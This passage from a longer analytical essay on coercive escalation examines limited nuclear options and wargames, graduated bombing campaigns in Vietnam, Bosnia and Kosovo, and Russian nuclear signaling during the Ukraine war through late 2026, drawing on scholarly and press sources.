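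Colby's strategy may also require more than one strike, with each round showing the enemy more clearly that it cannot gain by continuing. If each exchange had a 90 percent chance of staying limited, the chance of all five staying limited in a series of five would be 59 percent. The enemy would need a strong incentive for restraint each time, even as the damage mounted and communications got worse.

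### Games, exercises and the missing evidence

No one has used nuclear weapons against a country that could retaliate with its own, so planners have had to rely on exercises and wargames, whose results conflict.

The most famous war game involving limited nuclear strikes is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June 1983 with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger taking part. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the political scientist Paul Bracken, a participant, wrote that the American side used limited nuclear strikes to bring the Soviet side to its senses. The Soviet team responded with a massive attack, and the simulated war killed half a billion people in its first exchanges. Bracken thought the result discredited limited nuclear war among the officials who saw it. His account is the best-known public one, but much of the official report remains secret, so outsiders cannot easily check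 why the players escalated or how much the organizers steered them. Even an undisputed account would be evidence from only one game with one group of players.

Other American games turned out differently. Reid Pauly studied declassified political-military games from 1958 to 1972 and found senior players generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes two discussions inside the Obama administration of a scenario in which Russia invades a Baltic state and then uses a low-yield nuclear weapon against NATO forces. A group of deputies chose a conventional response. Their superiors later chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had played no part in the attack. If Kaplan's account is right, the American response depended on which officials were deciding, and a Russian planner could hardly have predicted it.

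Warsaw Pact exercises offer more evidence about the effects of battlefield use. Harrison Menke, a Pentagon adviser who also spoke at the symposium, described a 1974 command exercise in which a simulated NATO nuclear strike cost some units half their strength and virtually destroyed the Soviet Third Shock Army. Soviet studies in the same decade concluded that all significant movement would stop for several days. Since the Soviet plan depended on a rapid advance, some generals began to doubt that they could fight a nuclear war successfully. This evidence supports the argument that battlefield strikes could have denied the Soviet Union a victory, but it also shows how much destruction planners could count as "tactical" use.

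Warden concludes that neither superpower ever found a way to use nuclear weapons in Europe that it trusted to both bring a military advantage and limit the risk of escalation. The exercises cannot establish whether the two governments would have stopped in time. Players know they are in a game, and their families are not in the target area. That might make them more willing to escalate than real leaders, or less willing if they are free of the fear and anger that could drive real leaders to escalate.

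### American policy up to 2026

The United States has kept its limited nuclear options and is adding to them. The Biden administration retained the W76-2 in its 2022 review but tried to cancel another weapon from the 2018 plan, a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines. Congress continued to fund the missile, and the Navy expects to field it in the 2030s. Kamp reports that the United States has also returned nuclear bombs to the Lakenheath air base in Britain, after withdrawing them in 2008.

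NATO has not decided what message it would send by using the nuclear weapons meant to protect it. According to Kamp, NATO ended its standing nuclear plans in the 1990s and in late 2025 still had no agreed nuclear strategy. Kamp thinks NATO should rely on conventional forces for as long as possible and consider nuclear use only if Russia has already attacked it with nuclear weapons or is about to.

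American strategists also want their opponents to hold two conflicting beliefs. In his preface to Warden's study, Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, argues that Russia, China and North Korea increasingly think they could keep a nuclear war limited and win it, and that the United States should take away this confidence. Colby's strategy, however, requires the same governments to trust that an American nuclear strike will stay limited. A Russian general convinced that any nuclear strike will get out of control is less likely to order the first one, but he also has less reason to believe that an American strike near his troops will be the last.

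## Graduated air campaigns from Rolling Thunder to Kosovo

Conventional bombing, unlike limited nuclear options, has a long record in war. The United States and its allies have repeatedly tried to coerce opponents by intensifying it over weeks or years, which strategists call graduated pressure. Each step hurts the opponent a little, and the attacker relies on the threat of the next step to persuade the opponent to concede. The attacker may also pause the bombing so that the opponent can reply without appearing to negotiate under fire.

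### How a step is meant to persuade

The leading study of coercive bombing is *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the American political scientist Robert Pape. Byman and Waxman (2000), in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, quote his account of the target's decision, in which the target weighs what it would lose by conceding against the harm it would suffer by resisting. Let V be the value to the target of what the attacker demands, q the chance of keeping it by resisting, and C the further harm the target expects if it resists. In a simple version, the target concedes when

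C > qV.

Suppose V is 100 and q is 0.6, so that resisting is worth 60 to the target before accounting for the bombing. If each month of bombing reduces the target's payoff by 10, it holds out when it expects four more months (C is 40) but gives in when it expects seven (C is 70). The months it has already endured don't matter, because conceding won't undo them. A small step therefore works only by changing what the target expects next.

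Four more months of bombing at the same intensity can also be enough if the attacker cripples the target's army, so that q falls to 0.3, or halves its own demand, so that V falls to 50. Either way, resisting is worth only 30. Much of the argument over graduated bombing is about which of these three quantities decided the result.

Byman and Waxman warn that such formulas make the target look passive. A target can move its factories, arrest its critics or find ways to hurt the attacker, and slow bombing gives it more time to do so.

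### Rolling Thunder

The United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder from 2 March 1965 until the end of October 1968. President Johnson wanted North Vietnam to stop supporting an insurgency against the American-backed government of South Vietnam. In November 1964 a group of his officials had outlined an approach they called "progressive squeeze-and-talk". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to hit a list of 94 targets in quick succession, but Johnson feared that this would bring China into the war.

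John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense whom Schelling advised, helped plan Rolling Thunder. Military Strategy Magazine presumes that Schelling's ideas shaped McNaughton's expectations for the bombing but adds that the extent of Schelling's involvement remains unclear. The campaign did not meet all of Schelling's conditions for coercion. One was to give the enemy a specific and adequate time to comply, and Rolling Thunder had no deadline. As Biddle explains, an enemy under no deadline has no particular reason to act now.

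Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets over Tuesday lunches at the White House. In the first weeks, Washington also set the timing of the strikes and the number of aircraft. Pilots needed special permission to bomb within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi or 10 of the port of Haiphong, and they could almost never bomb the inner part of either zone. They also had to stay out of a strip along the Chinese border. By sparing these areas, Johnson kept targets he could still threaten to bomb and tried to reassure China and the Soviet Union.

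| When | Main change in the bombing |
|---|---|
| March 1965 | Barracks, depots and radar sites in the south of North Vietnam |
| Later in 1965 | Bridges, roads and railways, moving gradually north |
| June 1966 | Oil depots at Hanoi and Haiphong |
| Spring 1967 | Power plants, a steelworks and airfields |
| April 1968 | Bombing only in the south of the country |
| November 1968 | Complete halt |

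According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's internal history of the war, American aircraft flew 55,000 sorties (individual flights) against North Vietnam in 1965 and 148,000 in 1966. Bomb tonnage rose from 33,000 to 128,000, and American losses rose from 171 to 318 aircraft. In *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), the historian Mark Clodfelter put the campaign's total at 643,000 tons of bombs. The United States lost more than 900 aircraft over the whole campaign.

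According to costly signaling theory, American losses in Rolling Thunder should have convinced Hanoi that Johnson was not bluffing. The CIA estimated that in 1966 the United States spent $9.60 to do one dollar's worth of damage. But this expense also gave Hanoi a reason to expect that the Americans would eventually tire of the war. Byman and Waxman quote Ho Chi Minh's warning that the Americans would lose the war even if they killed ten of his men for every one they lost.

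American officials also read Hanoi's moves as signals, sometimes wrongly. In the spring of 1965, they saw North Vietnam building sites for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles but did not attack the sites. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, recalled in his memoirs that McNaughton had dismissed the missiles as a political gesture by Moscow that Hanoi would not use. In July, one of the missiles shot down an American fighter.

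### The pauses and Hanoi's reading of them

Johnson stopped the bombing for several days in May 1965. In a secret message, his government told Hanoi that it would watch whether attacks in the South declined, and implied that the bombing would resume if they did not. The North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow returned the message, and Hanoi publicly denounced the pause as a trick. A longer pause lasted 37 days, from Christmas Eve 1965 to the end of January 1966. The North Vietnamese used it to repair roads and move supplies, and Ho Chi Minh dismissed the American peace campaign that accompanied it as a deception.

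Washington meant these pauses to signal restraint, but Hanoi saw them as ultimatums because the United States reserved the right to resume bombing and wanted something in return for stopping. Hanoi insisted that the United States end the bombing unconditionally before any talks. American officials also had trouble telling whether a quiet week in the South during a pause was a deliberate concession.

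In *When Governments Collide* (1980), the political scientist Wallace Thies concluded from these exchanges that Washington could not coordinate force and diplomacy as finely as its plan required. The large organizations that carried them out often did not know what the others were doing. In December 1966, Polish diplomats were trying to arrange talks in Warsaw when American aircraft bombed targets near the centre of Hanoi. Johnson had approved the raids weeks earlier, and bad weather had delayed them. The talks never took place, and historians disagree about whether they would have achieved anything.

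On 31 March 1968, Johnson announced that he would limit the bombing of North Vietnam to the south of the country and would not run for re-election. Hanoi responded within days by agreeing to meet, but it did not give up its aims in South Vietnam. Johnson was under heavy pressure at home after the communists' Tet offensive, so Hanoi could reasonably have concluded that its own coercion was working.

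### Deliberate Force

NATO's bombing of the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, Operation Deliberate Force, was much shorter. It followed a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo in late August. NATO demanded that the Serbs stop attacking the city, pull back their heavy weapons and reopen the roads and airport. It suspended the bombing after two days to let them comply, and resumed on 5 September when they did not. They agreed on 14 September, after allied aircraft had flown about 3,500 sorties.

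In this case the pause came with a specific demand that observers could check. Byman and Waxman point out that the Serbs were also losing ground to Croat and Bosnian Muslim forces as NATO struck Serb communications and supplies, so even limited bombing left the Serbs open to further defeats. Byman and Waxman think this success may have led officials to expect another quick result in Kosovo.

### Kosovo

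Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. In early 1999, Yugoslav president Slobodan Milosevic refused to sign the Rambouillet Agreement, which would have given the province autonomy under a NATO-led peacekeeping force. NATO even offered to disarm the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), the Albanian rebels fighting Serbian rule. NATO's aims were so limited that most observers, including those in Belgrade, thought a long bombing campaign would be disproportionate and therefore unlikely (Brookings 2016).

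The bombing began on 24 March. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, shows that NATO had done little to prepare for a long campaign. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that evening that she did not expect a long operation, and President Clinton said he did not intend to send troops to fight. On the first night, allied aircraft flew about 400 sorties, including 120 strike sorties against 40 targets. NATO governments removed some targets from the list. For others, planners chose smaller bombs that were less likely to kill civilians but also less likely to destroy the target.

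In the first nine days of the Kosovo campaign, only 15 percent of NATO's 2,700 sorties were bombing missions, partly because of bad weather. NATO took 12 days to fly as many strikes as the American-led coalition flew in the first 12 hours of its 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Serbian forces meanwhile accelerated their expulsion of ethnic Albanians. By the end of the war they had displaced almost a million people and killed thousands.

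NATO first bombed air defences. After a few days it added supply routes and Serbian forces in the field, and then bridges, oil refineries and factories. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, wanted to move faster, but on the sixth day allied leaders refused to let him bomb the defence and interior ministries in Belgrade. The Dutch government would not approve an attack on a presidential palace that contained a Rembrandt.

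Greek and Italian representatives called for a pause at Easter, but other officials feared that the alliance would struggle to resume bombing. NATO paused only for weather, and it rejected a ceasefire that Milosevic declared on 6 April. At a summit in Washington on 23–25 April, its leaders privately agreed that they would not lose. The attacks grew heavier, and on 24 May allied aircraft disabled the national power grid.

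On 2 June, the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, and the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, presented NATO's terms in Belgrade. Milosevic accepted the next day, and NATO ended its 78-day bombing campaign once Serbian forces had begun to withdraw. NATO used about 28,000 munitions, and according to Lambeth, its stray attacks killed no more than 500 civilians. Serbian fire brought down two allied aircraft but killed no NATO personnel.

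### Why Milosevic yielded

Lambeth's study and two others from 2000 and 2001 list broadly the same causes but give them different weight. Of the three, Hosmer's *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001) has the most detail on Milosevic's reasoning.

| Possible cause | Byman and Waxman | Hosmer | Lambeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of infrastructure and fear of more | Major | Main cause | Main cause |
| Loss of Russian support | Major | Major | Contributing |
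| Threat of a ground invasion | Major | Lesser | Lesser |
| Pressure from his circle | Part of the bombing's effect | Major | Possible |
| Damage to Serbian forces in Kosovo | Marginal | Minor | Minor |

Hosmer argues that Milosevic first expected a short campaign and then expected to outlast a long one. Milosevic thought that civilian deaths, lost pilots and the refugee crisis would divide NATO, and that Russia would press the alliance to stop. Instead, the expulsion of Kosovo Albanians united the allies. President Boris Yeltsin, who wanted good relations with the West and apparently expected an invasion, endorsed NATO's central demands.

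The bombing also made it politically possible for Milosevic to make concessions that might have driven him from power in March. Serbs rallied behind him at first, but after about a month they grew tired of air-raid alerts and worried about surviving the winter. Opposition politicians called for a settlement. The bombing was also destroying factories that belonged to some of his associates.

Milosevic and his officials said afterwards that they had expected NATO to destroy the rest of the country's bridges, factories and power plants if they refused its terms. Allied commanders thought their own governments were restricting them too much. Hosmer concludes that the war might have lasted longer if the Serbs had understood how tightly NATO limited its bombing.

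The case for the ground threat rests largely on timing. Byman and Waxman note that Milosevic came to terms on the day Clinton planned to discuss ground options with his generals. NATO had about 25,000 troops in Albania and Macedonia, and Serbian forces were fortifying likely invasion routes. But Germany and France opposed an invasion, and Hosmer cites Western estimates that deploying a large enough force would have taken two to three months. The threats of bombing and invasion also reinforced each other, because heavier bombing would have made an invasion easier. Clark, who thought the ground threat mattered, also told Congress that the air campaign's success was the one indispensable condition for victory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo*.

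None of this evidence comes from confidential Serbian records. Hosmer relied largely on statements by Milosevic and people who had dealt with him, and acknowledges that his conclusions are somewhat speculative. Milosevic had a reason to stress the bombing, since giving up a province to save lives looks better than giving it up because his only powerful supporter had deserted him. The US Air Force sponsored the two studies, Hosmer's and Lambeth's, that give bombing much more weight than the threat of invasion.

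### Did slow escalation look weak?

Many air commanders blame gradualism itself, because they think a slow start makes the attacker seem to lack resolve and gives the enemy time to adapt. Hanoi dispersed its oil and built up its air defences between steps. Lambeth thinks the weak first month in Kosovo almost certainly convinced Milosevic that he could outlast the attacks. He also thinks NATO let Milosevic's forces scatter and hide by ruling out ground troops. In the formula, the small first steps kept C low.

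A Hoover Institution essay criticizes officers for comparing every campaign with Vietnam as the example to avoid and the 1991 Gulf War as the one to follow, often without much thought. The Kosovo evidence is also mixed. Some argue that heavy bombing of Belgrade from the outset would have ended the war in a quarter to a third of the time. Hosmer doubts this because it took weeks for Russia to change its position and for Milosevic to see that NATO would hold together. Early destruction might even have convinced the Serbs that they had little left to lose.

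Hosmer also lists the rising intensity of the attacks among the reasons Serbian leaders expected worse. Graduated pressure depends on fear of the next step, and in Kosovo that fear seems to have worked, though only after ten weeks. In North Vietnam, larger steps over more than three years did not have that effect, so slowness alone does not explain the difference. The NATO allies could not easily have started with heavier attacks, because they had agreed to bomb only reluctantly and accepted sensitive targets only after milder attacks had failed. Lambeth, a critic of gradualism, concedes that no other strategy seemed politically workable.

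### Did bombing have to defeat the enemy's strategy?

Pape argues that punishing civilians from the air rarely coerces a government, because states endure a great deal for important aims and bombing often turns the public against the attacker. He argues that bombing succeeds mainly through denial, by convincing the enemy that its military strategy will fail.

Vietnam is good evidence that bombing works better when it makes the enemy more likely to lose on the ground. Clodfelter reports a 1967 American estimate that communist forces in the South needed only 34 tons of supplies a day from outside. Bombers could hardly cut off so little, so more bombing of the North did not make the insurgents much more likely to lose. The American Linebacker campaign of 1972 was more effective because North Vietnam had invaded the South with tanks and artillery that needed fuel and ammunition. Bosnia also fits,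 since the strikes there helped armies that were already taking territory from the Serbs.

Kosovo does not fit easily with Pape's emphasis on denial. NATO devoted about 30 percent of its sorties to Serbian forces, yet those forces survived largely intact and carried out most of their missions, because small units could expel villagers without heavy weapons or many supplies. Byman and Waxman think this confirms Pape's view that denial must defeat the enemy's particular strategy, but Milosevic gave way even though denial had failed. Crane (2001), in *Sky High*, attributes the result to imposing costs, the method the United States had tried in Korea and Vietnam, and says that it caused massive destruction of civilian infrastructure. Pape can reply that the prospect of an invasion threatened Milosevic's hold on Kosovo, but this would support his thesis only if Milosevic feared an invasion more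 than Hosmer and Lambeth believe he did.

### Did the demands decide the result?

Another explanation is that V differed between the two cases. In 1965 the United States asked North Vietnam to give up unifying the country, its leaders' central aim. In 1995 NATO asked the Bosnian Serbs to move their guns away from one city. Concessions of such different value should require different amounts of pressure, however skilfully the attacker applies it.

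The terms also changed during the Kosovo war. The proposed Rambouillet agreement would have given NATO forces access to all of Yugoslavia and opened the way to a referendum on Kosovo's future. The final settlement confined NATO to Kosovo, dropped the referendum and gave the United Nations the leading civilian role. Milosevic used these changes to claim a partial victory.

But in June Milosevic had to withdraw all his forces from Kosovo, a harsher term than the one he had refused in March. He still lost control of a province he had built his career on. The smaller concessions may have made the terms easier to accept, but they can hardly explain by themselves why he changed his mind.

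### Evidence from a few campaigns

Kosovo and Vietnam refute the claims that graduated bombing always fails or always works. A government may give way to bombing that starts slowly and leaves its army largely intact, as Yugoslavia's did over Kosovo, but an attacker can also keep escalating for years without getting what it wants, as the United States did in Vietnam.

These cases are much less useful for deciding which cause matters most, because several causes changed at once. Clodfelter attributes the better results of 1972 to both North Vietnam's use of conventional forces and more modest American aims. In the formula, q and V both fell, so the comparison cannot separate Pape's explanation from the one based on demands. In 1999, Russia's change of position, heavier bombing and talk of an invasion all came within a few weeks.

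Success rates from so few campaigns are also unreliable. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies which found that attempts at compellence succeed about 35 percent of the time. If each of three independent campaigns had that chance of success, at least two would succeed about 28 percent of the time. Two successes after Rolling Thunder therefore don't show that graduated bombing works better than other kinds of coercion, or that NATO had learned how to do it.

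Byman and Waxman also propose measuring how much an increase in bombing raises the probability that the target will concede, given all the other pressures on it. This avoids treating every concession as a victory for air power and every refusal as proof that bombing did nothing, but it requires knowing what the target would have done without the increase. That is hard to learn by comparing gradual campaigns with sudden ones, because governments tend to choose gradual bombing when they are reluctant to fight. A target that holds out may be responding to that reluctance as much as to the slow pace of the attacks.

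## Russian nuclear signaling and the war in Ukraine

NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo alarmed Russian military planners because Russia's conventional forces were too weak to stop a similar campaign against Russia. Some proposed to compensate with small nuclear strikes, an idea Western officials later called "escalate to de-escalate". These officials feared that if Russia were losing a conventional war, or wanted to keep territory it had just seized, it would use a few nuclear weapons to force NATO to end the war on Russia's terms.

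Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its leaders have repeatedly made nuclear threats against the NATO countries that arm Ukraine, but by late November 2026 they had not used a nuclear weapon. The war is therefore good evidence about nuclear threats but only indirect evidence about what Russia expects a nuclear strike to achieve.

### What Russian officers proposed

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration concluded that Russia threatened and rehearsed limited nuclear first use in the mistaken belief that this could paralyse NATO. Kroenig (2016) had warned that NATO lacked the policies and forces to deter or answer such a strike. In *How the “Escalation Strategy” Evolved in Russia’s Security Policy*, Sinovets (2021) traces the strategy to Russia's 2000 military doctrine. She argues that it began as a deterrent when Russia's conventional forces were weak and became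 more coercive, especially after the 2014 Ukraine crisis.

Much of the evidence comes from Russian military journals. Kofman, Fink and Edmonds (2020), in *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, built on earlier work by Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, Olga Oliker and others, and collected more than 700 Russian articles on deterrence and nuclear issues. In one from 1997, two analysts proposed a series of nuclear steps that began with low-yield strikes on enemy troops. One of them, M. E. Sosnovskiy, published a longer series with other coauthors in 1999, which began more gently:

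1. A single explosion over desert or water, or on a minor military target with few or no people.
2. Single strikes on transport hubs or parts of the attacking force, without heavy enemy losses.
3. A group of strikes on the main enemy force in one sector.
4. Concentrated strikes in one or more sectors, if the defence is failing.
5. Mass strikes on enemy forces in the theatre of military action.
6. Mass strikes across the whole theatre of war, coordinated with strategic nuclear forces if Russia is using them.

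The 1999 article also proposed occasional strikes outside the combat zone, on military targets far from large populations, to end the fighting.

These proposals closely resemble what Western officials feared, but Kofman and colleagues reject "escalate to de-escalate" as a simplistic and erroneous summary of Russian thinking. They cannot tell from open sources whether the proposals became plans, and they say the articles may have been partly a message to Western readers. Researchers at a General Staff institute described limited nuclear use as an "extreme" measure against an attack, while analysts at another institute favoured early use. Most participants in the 1990s debate expected conventional precision weapons to take over some of these tasks from nuclear weapons. Once Russia had such weapons, military writers came to prefer them for small wars and for the early stages of larger ones.

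Russian officers also wanted to control the damage closely. They wrote of "deterrent damage", which Russia would inflict in doses and increase according to the enemy's reaction. A 2010 Russian policy document defined it as damage greater than the benefit the aggressor expects from using force. As with graduated bombing, the side inflicting the damage has to know what its enemy values. Around 2015, Russian analysts had no scientific method for choosing the dose, and they still treated the question as open in articles from 2016 and 2017.

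In *Russia's Nuclear Doctrine*, Oliker found the evidence that Russia had lowered its threshold for nuclear use "far from convincing". She thought Russian leaders wanted others to take Russia seriously and so were reminding them that escalation was possible. Trachtenberg quotes Kofman and Fink as writing that the Russian military does not believe limited nuclear use must lead to uncontrolled escalation. The sceptics mainly dispute how early Russia would use nuclear weapons and how confident it would be of the result. A desperate government might risk a small strike even if it did not believe it could prevent a larger war.

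Russia may also fear the American response to a small strike. A paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that Russian fears of an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces became especially acute after 2017 and could make graduated nuclear use harder. Russian military journals show that officers developed options for limited nuclear use in a war against a stronger enemy, but Kofman and colleagues say explicitly that military writings cannot settle whether a president would choose one.

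### The official thresholds of 2020 and 2024

*New Document Consolidates Russia's Nuclear Policy in One Place* (Oliker, 2020) explains that earlier statements of Russia's nuclear deterrence policy were classified. The Kremlin published one for the first time in June 2020. War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* noted that the six-page document did not overturn existing military doctrine. The document said that in a war, nuclear deterrence should prevent escalation and help end the fighting on terms acceptable to Russia. Both sides of the debate could cite this sentence, because it could describe a plan for a coercive strike or merely the hope that the enemy's fear of nuclear weapons would limit the war.

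In November 2024 Putin approved a new version with broader conditions for nuclear use.

| Situation | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Threatens the very existence of the Russian state | Creates a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Warning of an attack through the air | Reliable information about a launch of ballistic missiles | Also covers a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border |
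| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | Not treated as a separate case | Counts as a joint attack by both |

Both versions also allowed a nuclear response to the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and to attacks on sites that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation.

The last change in the table closely fits Ukraine and its American, British and French suppliers. Putin had announced the main revisions in September 2024, while those governments were debating whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia. But the wider conditions do not oblige Russia to act when they are met. The president still decides what counts as "critical", so the new text mainly lets him make threats in more situations.

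### The signals in order

Russia's nuclear signals since 2022 fall into four kinds. Missile tests and exercises count here as movements of forces, because they attack nobody.

| Date | Signal | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Putin warns countries that interfere of consequences they have never experienced | Statement |
| 27 February 2022 | He orders Russia's deterrent forces onto a "special mode of combat duty" | Movement of forces, at least on paper |
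| September 2022 | He promises to defend Russian territory by all available means and declares four Ukrainian regions part of Russia | Statement |
| October 2022 | Russian officials accuse Ukraine of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb" | Statement |
| March–June 2023 | Putin announces the stationing of tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, then says the first have arrived | Movement of forces |
| October 2023 | He announces a test of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Movement of forces |
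| May–June 2024 | Russian troops practise using tactical nuclear weapons | Movement of forces |
| 19 November 2024 | Russia publishes its new nuclear policy | Change of doctrine |
| 21 November 2024 | It fires an Oreshnik missile at Dnipro | Demonstrative use |
| October 2025 | Putin announces tests of Burevestnik and of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Movement of forces |
| 9 January 2026 | Russia fires an Oreshnik at the Lviv region | Demonstrative use |
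| 24 May 2026 | It fires an Oreshnik at Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv | Demonstrative use |
| August 2026 | It tests a mobile intercontinental missile | Movement of forces |
| September–October 2026 | It warns NATO that it would defend Kaliningrad with nuclear weapons | Statement |
| October 2026 | It tests a Bulava missile from a submarine | Movement of forces |
| November 2026 | Senior officials renew their nuclear warnings | Statement |

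This list leaves out many smaller threats. Vatnik Soup's *Russian Nuclear Threats Timeline* lists 130 threats and grades them by who made them. Vatnik Soup campaigns against Russian propaganda, and its total depends on what its compilers count as a threat.

Statements dominate such counts because they are easy to make. Even the alert of February 2022 involved little visible activity, and American officials saw no significant change in Russia's nuclear forces. They were much more worried in the autumn of 2022, both because of Putin's words and because Ukraine was recapturing territory and Russian troops risked encirclement near Kherson. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence at one point put the chance of nuclear use at 50 percent.

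Tests are harder to interpret because armed forces need them anyway. The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Conducts Mobile ICBM Test* (2026) reports that the August launch from the Plesetsk cosmodrome was combat training. The Bulava's warheads landed at a test range more than 600 kilometres from Norway and Finland, a day after the leaders of both countries had spoken with Putin by telephone. The timing looks deliberate, but Infobae's *Rusia probó el lanzamiento de un misil Bulavá desde un submarino nuclear* (2026) reports that the defence ministry called the launch part of its training plan and that Russia has tested the missile more than 40 times.

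A test can also fail or reveal a weakness. Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that many Western experts were already sceptical about Burevestnik when Putin announced its first successful test. Burevestnik was one of six weapons he unveiled in 2018, some of which have suffered technical problems and delays, according to Cole's *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (2026).

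### The Oreshnik strikes

Oreshnik is a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and reach most of Europe. Russia first fired one on 21 November 2024, two days after Ukraine first used American ATACMS missiles against targets inside Russia. The Oreshnik hit an arms factory in Dnipro. That evening, Putin said Russia was entitled to strike military sites in countries whose weapons Ukraine fired at Russia.

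Russia notified Washington about 30 minutes before the launch, through a channel the two governments maintain to reduce nuclear risks. The notice showed that Russia wanted to avoid a nuclear war over the strike. It also made the strike less risky for Russia, and therefore weaker evidence of resolve.

Russia kept the damage low. None of the three Oreshnik missiles it had fired by September 2026 carried a live warhead, according to 24 Chasa's *Украйна алармира за вероятна руска атака с балистичната ракета „Орешник“*. Ukraine's allies learned that the Oreshnik could reach them, but they had no reason to doubt that other Russian missiles already could. Ukraine fired more ATACMS into Russia within days.

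The January 2026 strike hit western Ukraine, close to Poland and the supply routes for Western aid. Russia's defence ministry described it as retaliation for a drone attack on one of Putin's residences, an attack that both Ukraine and President Trump said had not happened. KIOS's *Russia uses its new Oreshnik missile in a big attack on Ukraine* (2026) notes that the strike came days after Ukraine and its allies had reported progress on plans to protect the country after a peace deal. The strike was part of a much larger bombardment that killed at least four people in Kyiv and left about half of the city's apartment buildings without heat. The bombardment included hundreds of drones, which made any carefully limited message harder to discern.

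In May Russia again fired the Oreshnik during a huge attack, this time with 600 drones and 90 missiles. The defence ministry said Russia had struck command posts, air bases and arms factories, Financial Express' *Russia uses nuclear-capable Oreshnik in one of the war's biggest attacks* reports. Eleven days later, Putin gave a different account, saying that Russia had "simply struck where it was convenient to observe the results" and had sent drones to measure the damage to a barn. He added that the results would inform a decision on using the missile fully, including against targets in populated areas, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia launched Oreshnik missile at Ukraine to 'observe' results for future use*.

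Putin's claim that Russia had aimed at a barn presented the strike as a test and a threat, but it may also have been an excuse for a miss. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes a leaked factory letter suggesting that a fault in the guidance system makes the missile miss by tens of kilometres. If the letter is authentic, Putin had good reason to make this claim.

Russia can also draw attention to the Oreshnik missile without launching it. In June 2026 Ukraine's air force warned of another possible Oreshnik strike while Russia was reportedly conducting related drills (Orlova, 2026, *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*). In September a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee threatened a fourth launch in revenge for a naval drone attack on Sochi (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three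 times*). Ukraine has begun testing interceptors designed to hit the missile in near space, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests Space-Interceptor Weapons to Stop Russia’s Oreshnik Missiles*.

### What the threats delayed

If Putin's nuclear threats were meant to stop Western military aid to Ukraine, they failed. The stronger argument that they worked is that they slowed the aid. Ukraine's allies repeatedly refused to send certain weapons, or to let Ukraine use them freely, and later changed their minds.

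| Weapon or permission | Earlier refusal | Later approval |
|---|---|---|
| MiG-29 fighters | March 2022 | March 2023, from Poland and Slovakia |
| ATACMS missiles | May 2022 | Autumn 2023, with a longer-range version in spring 2024 |
| F-16 fighters | January 2023 | May 2023 for training, with the first aircraft arriving in summer 2024 |
| Firing American weapons into Russia | June 2022 | May 2024 near the border, and November 2024 for ATACMS |

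The first refusal is the clearest evidence that fear of escalation mattered. When the Pentagon rejected a Polish plan to transfer MiG-29s through an American base, it said publicly that Russia might mistake the transfer for escalation. The other decisions had several causes. American officers worried about their own stocks of ATACMS, and pilots needed months of training to fly the F-16.

*Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) argues that Putin manipulated uncertainty to deter NATO's support, much as the theory of brinkmanship suggests. President Biden wanted to help Ukraine defend itself while avoiding a war between NATO and Russia, and his administration learned from experience how far it could go. This approach made each decision safer but gave Russia time to prepare. Russian troops built deep defensive lines in the winter of 2022–23, before most Western tanks reached Ukraine. American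 officials said that Russia had already moved most of the aircraft that ATACMS missiles might have hit by the time Washington let Ukraine fire them into Russia.

It is less clear whether the threats kept NATO troops out of the war. In December 2021, before the invasion and the main threats, Biden had already ruled out sending Americans to fight in Ukraine. Russia's arsenal may have been enough to deter him, even if Putin had never mentioned it.

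### Crossed lines and the invasion of Kursk

Ukraine has crossed several lines that Russian leaders appeared to draw. In September 2022 Putin promised to defend all of Russia's territory, including the four regions he was annexing. Ukrainian troops recaptured the town of Lyman the day after the annexation ceremony and the city of Kherson six weeks later. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at bases deep inside Russia, although Russian policy listed attacks on sites needed for nuclear retaliation as possible grounds for nuclear use. Russia responded each time with conventional weapons.

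Ukraine challenged Russia's nuclear threats most directly on 6 August 2024, when its troops invaded Russia's Kursk region. Within weeks they held about 1,000 square kilometres. Russia took until the following spring to drive most of them out, with help from North Korean soldiers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the invasion had shown that Western ideas about Russian red lines were naive. He also said Ukraine had kept its preparations secret because many people would have thought the operation crossed the strictest of those lines. This suggests that the threats had influenced Ukraine's allies more than Ukraine itself.

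Ukraine occupied internationally recognized Russian territory in Kursk for months without provoking a nuclear strike. Russia may still have a nuclear threshold that the invasion, which was small and far from Moscow, did not reach. Its restraint was consistent with its published 2020 policy, then in force, which allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the state's existence was at risk. Russia may have broadened that wording in November 2024 partly to restore the credibility of a threat that the occupation had weakened.

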